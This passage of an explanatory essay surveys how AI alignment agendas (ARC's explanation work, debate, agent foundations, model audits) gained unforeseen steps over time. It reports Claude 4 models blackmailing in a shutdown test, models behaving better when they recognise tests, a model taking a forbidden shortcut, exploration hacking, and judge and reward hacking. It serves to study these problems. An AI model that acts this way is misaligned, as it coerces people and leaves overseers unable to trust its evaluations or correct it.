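ARC wrote that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered at a high level, and that the proposals converged more than it had expected. Several also contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. The convergence suggests that ARC had already found many of the more accessible ideas. Overlap can also help estimate what searchers have all missed when they work independently, but these entrants didn't, because the contest built on ARC's report, which had given them a common vocabulary, a common set of counterexamples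 and several half-finished strategies.

### From honest reporters to explanations

After the prize, ARC developed an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. Normally the predictor predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is in the room. If someone hacks the camera, it predicts the same image for a different reason. A system that could distinguish these reasons might flag the hack without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

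For this to work, researchers need a precise account of what makes something the reason for a model's output. A mathematical proof would usually be infeasible for a large neural network. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed studying heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

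Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are treated as independent, the estimated probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. If someone then shows that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate has to rise to 10⁻¹².

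This approach had many subproblems of its own. A summary of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists seven:

- measuring how good an explanation is
- directing effort towards behaviours that could be catastrophic
- avoiding cherry-picked explanations
- choosing a form in which to write explanations
- stating what formal properties they should have
- establishing that every behaviour has an explanation
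- handling patterns that a model has simply copied from its data

For the first of these, ARC proposed a method called surprise accounting in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, later examined the problem of finding explanations at all in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One reason for optimism he discusses is that gradient descent already solves a similar problem when it determines which facts a network should memorise and which it should compress into general rules.

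### A conjecture that explanations exist

The approach fails if some behaviours have no explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took its belief that every behaviour has one from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a formal conjecture about circuits.

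The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this form, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. One would expect about 2ⁿ hits, and the probability of none at all would be roughly

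(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, that is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with no hits almost certainly has some special structure. ARC conjectured that there is an efficient checking algorithm that accepts every circuit with no hits when given reasonably short advice about its structure. For 99% of random circuits, no advice should make the algorithm accept.

This statement took several attempts. In the first, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. The first problem was that many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always have a constant output, so this isn't surprising. The second was that an algorithm could check for it by trying a few inputs, without any explanation. The next version, about circuits that never output all zeros, fixed only the second problem. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both.

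If someone disproved the conjecture for a reason that matters, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

### Matching random sampling

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, calls ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to translate into experiments on current models. In 2025, ARC adopted a goal with a clear test for success. It wanted to estimate a network's average output by analysing the network itself, at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a catastrophe.

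Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the underlying conjecture the matching sampling principle. Take a network M with weights θ, a context c that specifies the question, and random inputs x. An estimator G gets the weights, a short explanation and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

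E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The right-hand side is the squared error of sampling. With ε = 0.01, for example, G has to be as accurate as 10,000 random samples.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose it examines 100 numbers below 2³⁰, scores each one +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and gets a total of +20. Sampling would estimate the average score for all numbers below 2³⁰ as 20/100, or 0.2. Given no reason to expect a pattern, a mechanistic estimator treats the remaining scores as averaging zero and estimates 20/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

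ARC's first version had no context c, so an explanation could satisfy it just by containing the answer. Requiring one explanation to work for many contexts fixes this. But a good explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC added a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. If that takes as much compute as the training, the total compute doubles, which ARC would consider a small overhead.

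Researchers have made progress on simple cases. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described moving from studying rare outputs of language models to studying networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then beat sampling on wide networks made only of MLP layers, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and higher-order statistics (cumulants) of the activations layer by layer. For a network n neurons wide with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of their method takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough.

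In tests at a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The work also required a small unforeseen step, because errors in the simplest form of the method don't shrink as networks get wider. Wu and colleagues found the necessary corrections by analyzing the errors theoretically, and confirmed that the method fails without them.

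The method was especially good at rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. Wu and colleagues list very deep networks, narrow networks, trained networks and real data among the open problems, so most of the work needed to apply the method to a modern language model remains to be done.

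### ARC's list in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the current plan. ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it to a model, use the record to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan requires estimators that work for many kinds of network, tools for identifying structure, a way to handle real-world data, and a definition of good behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an optional fifth ingredient.

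According to the account, much is still missing. In its work on identifying structure, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It has spent very little time on real data, and the author considers defining good behaviour the most neglected part of the agenda. Nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner".

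The 2026 plan requires watching training partly because of a counterexample from 2022, the same kind of obfuscation that defeated some of the prize proposals. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program computes. If a model's weights could be scrambled this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, but an observer who had followed the training might still know how the model worked.

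ARC has also started another contest, to improve its estimators for random networks. The judges of the 2022 prize had to make what they called "many fuzzy judgment calls", but the organisers of the new contest can check an estimator against the result of a very long sampling run.

### Conjectures and AI-produced mathematics

There is no known proof or disproof of ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, from people or from AI, even though AI systems have recently solved many open problems in mathematics. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself, but the paper doesn't prove the conjecture.

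The conjecture may never be proved. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers might still find a checking algorithm that seems to work. ARC also worries that the conjecture could be true for an uninteresting reason, such as a clever algorithm that relies on sampling, in which case ARC would want to revise the conjecture.

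A theorem prover could not yet prove or disprove the matching sampling principle, because nobody has formally defined "mechanistic". Wu and colleagues proved a special case for random networks.

### The worst-case objection

A counterexample only has to be possible, so the builder-breaker method can add requirements that no real system would impose. Real networks don't perform tidy inference in a Bayes net. According to Christiano and colleagues, some optimists think a reporter trained on easy questions might answer hard ones honestly. Others accept that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent systems, but expect weaker systems to help solve it first.

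ARC's main reply is that a method that works on AI of about human level might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. ARC also argues that real predictors probably do something like Bayes net inference among other things, and that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy network and fail on a simple one. Simple cases are also faster to study, because researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build one. Even if no worst-case solution exists, experimenters who know how strategies could fail will know what to look for.

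The argument about timing has become stronger as models have improved more quickly, but the argument about simple cases is weaker because real networks may have helpful regularities that an invented one lacks. When judging the prize, ARC rejected reporters that read a fixed set of activations, because a predictor might store facts in unpredictable places. Yet the linear probes that DeepMind tested also read from fixed places, and they recognised harmful requests in unfamiliar datasets almost perfectly. This shows that a useful detector can work without a step that a worst-case guarantee requires. It doesn't refute ARC, since people could label those requests and ELK concerns cases they can't label.

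ARC has since relaxed the standard for one version of the matching sampling principle, in which an algorithm builds the explanation during training. This version only requires good accuracy on average over the random choices made in training. The main version still covers every possible setting of the weights.

### Planned and added steps, 2021 to 2026

| Date | Step | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Find a training strategy that favours the direct translator | In the original plan, unsolved |
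| December 2021 | Solve ontology identification | In the original plan, unsolved |
| December 2021 | Handle predictors that contain learned optimisers | In the original plan, with only a rough idea of how |
| Early 2022 | Block hidden messages and obfuscated simulators | Added for particular strategies, so not required by the agenda |
| 2022 | Formalise heuristic arguments | Added |
| Between 2022 and 2025 | Define when an output has an abnormal cause | Added, now optional |
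| 2025 | Establish that explanations exist | Added, unproved |
| 2025 | Find explanations during training | Added |
| 2026 | Estimate averages over real-world data | Added, though earlier lists contain a related problem |

The agenda started with three main problems and later added five, one of which ARC now treats as optional. Whether all five count as unforeseen steps depends on whether the goal stayed the same. In 2021, ARC wanted a model to answer questions honestly. Its 2026 plan is to estimate and reduce the probability of catastrophe, which serves the same broader purpose but doesn't require a reporter. The first four additions are easier to count as unforeseen steps because they also served mechanistic anomaly detection, which was still aimed at the hacked camera.

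ARC hasn't finished any of the eight, so its record of almost five years shows how a list of problems can grow, but not how many new problems appear each time researchers solve one.

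## Debate and agent foundations: results that exposed further requirements

Two other theory programmes, AI safety via debate and agent foundations, have finished some of their steps, and the results showed that several other steps were missing. Debate is a way of supervising AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners.

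### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents considered decisive, rather than a full comparison of the two places.

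To estimate how much debate could achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of the question. Such a judge can supervise problems in the class NP by checking proposed solutions. With a debate of polynomial length, it can supervise everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

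For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She then has to say how many are in each half. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so she has to lie about at least one of them, and Bob picks a half she lied about. After about seven rounds, she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime, and the judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13.

A debate over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 1,000 rounds, and the judge only has to add and test one number for primality. But Bob has to know which half Alice lied about, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

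Irving and colleagues knew this was unrealistic. Their suggestions for future work included "richer theoretical models" with fallible judges and limited debaters, and they also worried about biased judges and unstable training. Their one experiment with AI debaters used a classifier as the judge. When the classifier could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

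### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the researchers kept changing the rules. When debaters were evasive, the researchers made them state explicit claims and argue about one at a time. Some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which an opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the argument continued. With human debaters, a teammate played the copy. The post lists seven problems of this kind, each with a solution.

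They had no solution for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose N is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, splits the possible factors up to √N into 1,024 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. If every range is equally likely to contain the factor, the honest debater can only say that each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

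Even a judge who could settle any of these claims would have only a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw by checking one, and about a 10% chance by checking 100. A 95% chance would require checking 973. An honest argument with 1,024 true steps looks much the same to the judge, because a dishonest opponent can insist that one step is wrong without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might explain why factors are so hard to find. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, where the honest debater had no such explanation. To build one, the dishonest debater chooses a related statement that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both that it is true and that it implies the false conclusion. One of these claims must be wrong. Splitting every claim this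 way for ten rounds produces 1,024 claims with one error among them.

Some debate researchers had hoped that debate could verify any argument made of steps people can check, however long. They came to think that people could trust only arguments that are short enough to check in full or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument, partly because experts rely on intuitions they can't spell out.

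Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that Irving and others had raised the general problem as a theoretical caveat years earlier. The experiments showed that it had to be solved, because dishonest debaters could often exploit it in ordinary language without looking dishonest.

### Two repairs

In doubly-efficient debate, the first debater writes out the whole argument, the second points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can win this game against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

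The proof assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had time. Because real judgements are noisy, the main theorem also limits how sensitive the final answer can be to them. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows with K², so an argument that is ten times as sensitive needs 100 times as many. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements, although constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary.

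The requirement to write everything out is a serious limitation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument people can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters can then explore only part of it, which allows obfuscation again.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the partial exploration but changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from there until a person judges the final claim. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's probability was and whether she got the direction right.

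Suppose Alice divides a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. If Alice keeps dividing this way for five levels, there are 1,024 final claims, and Bob gives each about a 0.1% chance of being false. The one she leads him to is probably true, so his error is tiny and she earns almost nothing. Under the original rules, Bob would have lost because he couldn't find the flaw.

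This protocol also has two main assumptions. The first is that some AI debater can correctly answer every subclaim in the honest argument. The second is stability. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

where ρ measures the argument's sensitivity. Suppose people accept that a drug works if most studies say so, and two-thirds do. One-sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. If exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is wrong only 1% of the time but the chain always fails.

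If a true answer has only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat them all. The protocol then fails to confirm the answer, which is safer than accepting a false one but not very useful. The bound on Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims per level, q. It contains the factor q · 2³ᵠ, which becomes about 655,000 times larger when q goes from 4 to 10.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. A manager who in 2025 marked obfuscated arguments as solved for stable problems would have relied on a faulty proof.

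### What the safety case still needed

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for the UK AI Security Institute. It covers a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre, where the main danger is that the agent sabotages the research. The paper's list of missing pieces comes partly from the programme's founder, Irving, who was a coauthor.

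The sketch makes four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means answering correctly in most cases, the agent stays about as honest once it is in use, and the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster. These depend on several conditions besides stability:

- **Exploration guarantees.** A model might deliberately avoid trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule it out.
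- **Good human input.** Random mistakes by judges should average out in training, but systematic biases won't.
- **Continued training.** Developers have to keep evaluating and retraining the agent while it works, in case its behaviour changes.
- **Low stakes.** A small number of harmful actions must not be enough to cause an unacceptable outcome.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are harmful, and sabotage requires ten harmful actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But an agent could have the same average error rate by taking no harmful actions in 99 runs and 100 in the next. Buhl and colleagues plan to reset the data centre between runs to prevent coordination across runs, but they acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate.

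Prover-estimator debate also brought back a problem from 2020, in which debaters change the meaning of a word partway through an argument. It doesn't include cross-examination, which had prevented this. Buhl and colleagues therefore list such inconsistencies as an open problem again and hope that a future protocol can combine the two methods.

"An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate" suggests that current techniques are not enough to turn its sketch into a strong safety argument. It lists open problems in five areas: better protocols, experiments, exploration hacking, high-stakes settings, and the step from honest answers to aligned actions. Not all of these are unforeseen steps. The 2018 paper, "AI Safety via Debate", said that debate would need other methods to handle changes between training and use, and a safe deployed system is a larger goal than an accurate training signal.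 Exploration hacking is a clearer example of an added requirement, because it could stop debate training from producing honest debaters.

### Theory and experiments since the safety case

The biggest theoretical advance of 2026 concerns stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob wins immediately if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks one of its subclaims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim, so he doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

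Suppose Alice relies on a majority of 99 papers and says that 66 support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support her, so Bob finds one about a quarter of the time by picking at random. With five levels of similar arguments, he catches her in roughly 1 in 1,024 debates (4⁵). About 3,000 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her, whereas the full argument has 9.5 billion final claims. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support her, being wrong about one of them could change the result, and Bob could object that the argument is too sensitive.

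The new protocol works for each question separately, while the earlier guarantee held only on average over many questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can only ask for human judgements and can't use information about how people reach them. Relaxing the stability requirement, as Buhl and colleagues had hoped to do, now seems to need either a richer model of human judgement or a different kind of debate.

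The experiments are encouraging about accuracy but less so about judges:

- In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained models on mathematics tasks with an AI judge. When they trained a single model directly on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising but accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.
- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which only one AI advises the judge. Debate did better in code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.
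- *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that longer debates made it harder to exploit the judge. Improving both debaters worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving one against a fixed critic, so self-play may matter less than the 2018 proposal assumed.
- *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that answers improved while models also learned to exploit the judge.

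These results support debate as a training method for tasks where researchers can check the answers. They provide much less evidence about how well human judges do on questions nobody can check. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) warns about that situation. A model may also become more accurate while still avoiding certain strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them.

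### Agents that cannot trust themselves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted to understand how an AI system could safely build a more capable successor. This seemingly simple problem led to the best-known obstacle in agent foundations, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in a 2013 paper and called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor is supposed to find proofs that the agent can't. Instead, it needs a general principle that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

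Löb's theorem makes this impossible. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. Let P be "releasing the toxin is safe". If the agent could prove the general principle for every action, it could prove it for this one, and could then prove that releasing the toxin is safe. It could prove any other action safe in the same way, so requiring a proof of safety would no longer protect anyone.

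The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, if it has a series of systems T₁₀, T₉ and so on, each strong enough to show that the next is reliable, it can build a successor that uses T₉. That successor can then build one that uses T₈. The series runs out after ten generations. An agent that is meant to improve itself indefinitely would lose some of its reasoning power each time it built a successor.

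### What logical induction solved

Another approach is to let agents be uncertain about mathematics. Standard probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's 2014 research agenda therefore listed logical uncertainty as a separate problem, along with trusting successors.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published a solution called logical induction. Their algorithm prices mathematical statements as if each were a ticket that pays $1 if someone proves the statement. At these prices, no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

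Suppose the tickets say that particular, very distant digits of π are 7, that no fast method can predict those digits, and that about a tenth of them are 7s. If the algorithm kept pricing the tickets at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling them and make an average of 10 cents on each. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents. The algorithm learns many other patterns in the same way, long before it can prove the individual statements.

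A logical inductor can also trust its own future beliefs to a large extent. Roughly, conditional on its future self giving a statement a probability of at least 70%, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 70%. Löb's theorem does not prevent this because the inductor never needs a proof that all its conclusions are true.

Logical induction was a major result, but it solved the problem for beliefs more than for actions. An agent also has to work out what would happen if it took an action that it can predict it won't take, and logical induction doesn't provide a satisfactory way to do this. Its guarantees apply in the long run, with no useful limit on how many mistakes the algorithm makes first, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

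Researchers later also questioned assumptions about the agent itself. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) singled out two public projects. Cartesian frames treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as something to derive, whereas older models assume it. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. MIRI hoped it would also help with self-reflection and with combining probability and logic, both still open problems four years after logical induction.

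### What MIRI said about its pace

The same update announced a setback in a different part of MIRI's work. In 2017, MIRI began a largely non-public effort to find new foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on the usual machine learning methods. In December 2019, it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed".

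Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or mistakes in the underlying theory. Part of the reason for giving up was that the work was moving too slowly given how soon MIRI thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others looked for new approaches. In January 2024, MIRI said that alignment research across the whole field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

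The 2020 update is good evidence that a research group can misjudge its pace, but it doesn't identify a missing step. MIRI kept most of the project's plans private, so outsiders can't compare an early list of problems with a later one. The update also provides little evidence about the pace of the public work on agent foundations, which continued.

### John Wentworth's yearly plan

Alignment researcher John Wentworth publishes an account of his plan around the end of each year. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, he described a "median happy trajectory" with three main steps. First, researchers resolve basic confusions about agency and abstraction, well enough to make interpretability work reliably in new situations. Then they look through an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target. Finally, they "retarget the search", which means they take the AI's own process for finding ways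 to reach goals and redirect it toward that target.

In the 2025 update, Wentworth repeats the same three steps almost word for word and says the plan hasn't changed much over the past few years. This outline is too broad to reveal unforeseen steps, because almost any new problem in the theory of agency would count as one of the "fundamental confusions" in the first step. To compare the posts usefully, a reader would need a list of those confusions for each year, showing which ones Wentworth considered resolved.

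Wentworth puts the theory of abstraction before interpretability. The researchers who built SAEs started with the tool and later found that they couldn't tell whether its features were the right ones. If Wentworth is right, their roadmap was missing part of his first step.

### Planned and added steps

| Date | Step in the debate programme | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Train debaters to play close to their best | In the original plan |
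| May 2018 | Show that people can judge debates well enough | In the original plan, open |
| 2020 | Stop evasion, shifting meanings and similar tactics | Added; solved in the 2020 rules, partly reopened in 2025 |
| December 2020 | Handle obfuscated arguments | Added after an earlier general warning; solved in theory for stable arguments |
| 2025 | Find stable arguments for the questions that matter | Added; a related condition appeared in 2023 |
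| May 2025 | Rule out exploration hacking | Added |
| May 2025 | Keep a deployed system safe | Mostly a larger goal |

| Date | Step in agent foundations | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Let an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does | No earlier dated plan to compare; partly solved in 2016 |
| 2014 | Assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | In MIRI's 2014 agenda; solved in principle in 2016 |
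| 2014 | Reason about actions the agent won't take | In MIRI's 2014 agenda, open |
| 2016 | Get similar guarantees with realistic computing power | Possible addition |
| 2020 | Derive the boundary between agent and environment | Possible addition |

Debate gained four fairly clear steps in seven years. Agent foundations has no equally clear additions, but its plans weren't necessarily more complete. The public plans used headings broad enough to include most later problems, and MIRI didn't publish the plan that failed.

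## Alignment tests and training: steps added because the models changed

Companies that test and train their own models have also had to add steps because newer models behaved in ways that older ones didn't. Someone who had thought harder about the debate and interpretability plans could, in principle, have found their missing steps at once, because the problems already existed. A debater could have hidden a flaw in a long argument in 2018, and language models had hard-to-read neurons before anyone tried to read them.

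The plan was to test a model for bad behaviour, train against whatever turned up, and test again. This was more a working routine than a published roadmap, so it only loosely meets the requirement for a dated earlier plan. The best-documented example is Anthropic's agentic misalignment suite from 2025. Each test puts a model in a fictional workplace with a strong goal and a honeypot, which is a planted opportunity to reach the goal unethically. In one test, the model learns that it will soon be shut down and that an employee involved in the shutdown is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in this test.

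### A score of zero

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests (evaluation awareness). Anthropic's interpretability team measured the effect of this awareness by steering the model (changing its internal activations while it runs) to recognise tests less. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%.

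In about 13% of automated test transcripts, the model said it suspected it was being tested, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, couldn't rule out that this recognition partly explained the low rates of deception it had found.

A short formula shows how recognition distorts a score:

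measured rate = a · t + (1 − a) · u

Here a is the share of tests the model recognises as tests, t is how often it behaves badly in those, and u is how often it behaves badly in the rest. Suppose u is 10% and t is zero. A model that recognises 20% of its tests will behave badly in 8% of all tests, and one that recognises 80% will do so in 2%. The second model looks four times safer, although both behave equally badly when they think the situation is real.

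The 8% is an imprecise estimate of u, because steering can disturb a model in other ways. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in tests it couldn't tell apart from real use, so the 8% doesn't mean the whole improvement was an illusion.

For its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out most of the suite's results. In all three of the suite's scenarios (blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes), Haiku often said it was being tested. Anthropic wrote in the system card, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it didn't trust the suite to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. The suite had many variants of those three scenarios, so a model that recognised one variant would probably recognise the rest.

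The problem was partly expected. Anthropic had already used automated auditors to study situational awareness in Claude 4, but as one behaviour among several. Correcting the other scores for situational awareness became a separate task only once a model recognised tests often enough to make those scores doubtful.

### More realistic audits

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025. An auditor model invents a scenario from a short instruction and simulates the user and the tools. The model under test responds, and a third model judges the transcript.

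Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two changes to make the scenarios more realistic. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move seems implausible. The researchers also rewrote the instructions by hand, mainly to add concrete background, so that the auditor had less to make up. They tried to remove only accidental clues, such as inconsistent tool responses, because some scenarios can't test anything without an odd feature, like giving the model unusual authority.

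They ran the new version on ten models with two auditors. The rate at which Claude models stated that they were being tested fell by 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new instructions alone, and 47.3% with both. These are median relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 13% to about 7%.

Several models took less unrequested action in the new audits, probably because the added realism made the honeypots less prominent and the models missed them. A lower score can therefore mean that the audit didn't test the behaviour. The researchers also measured only recognition that the models put into words, and had no concrete evidence about recognition they didn't state. Anthropic called the changes "only a first step".

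Later work gave auditors material from real deployments. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supplying real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the audits' average "realism win rate" from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier cheating scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a more realistic test environment on top of Petri. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the environment as simulating a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Petri 3.0 can also use a model's actual system prompt and surrounding software, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

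Test recognition has continued to grow in newer models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for recognition that the model didn't state. A judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that internal signs of test recognition were linked to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 13% for Sonnet 4.5 isn't comparable, because it counted only recognition that the model stated in writing.

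cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour. In terms of the formula, 43% is some information about a, but nobody can correct the measured rate without also knowing how far t and u differ.

A small outside experiment suggests that successive models differ a lot in how they respond to being told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, on a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). If Fable 5.2 had already recognised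 a quarter of the ordinary runs as tests, and took the shortcut in 7% of those, its rate in the others would have been about 43%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice describes the results as very tentative. If they hold up, a correction for test recognition worked out on Fable 5.1 would have been useless for the next release.

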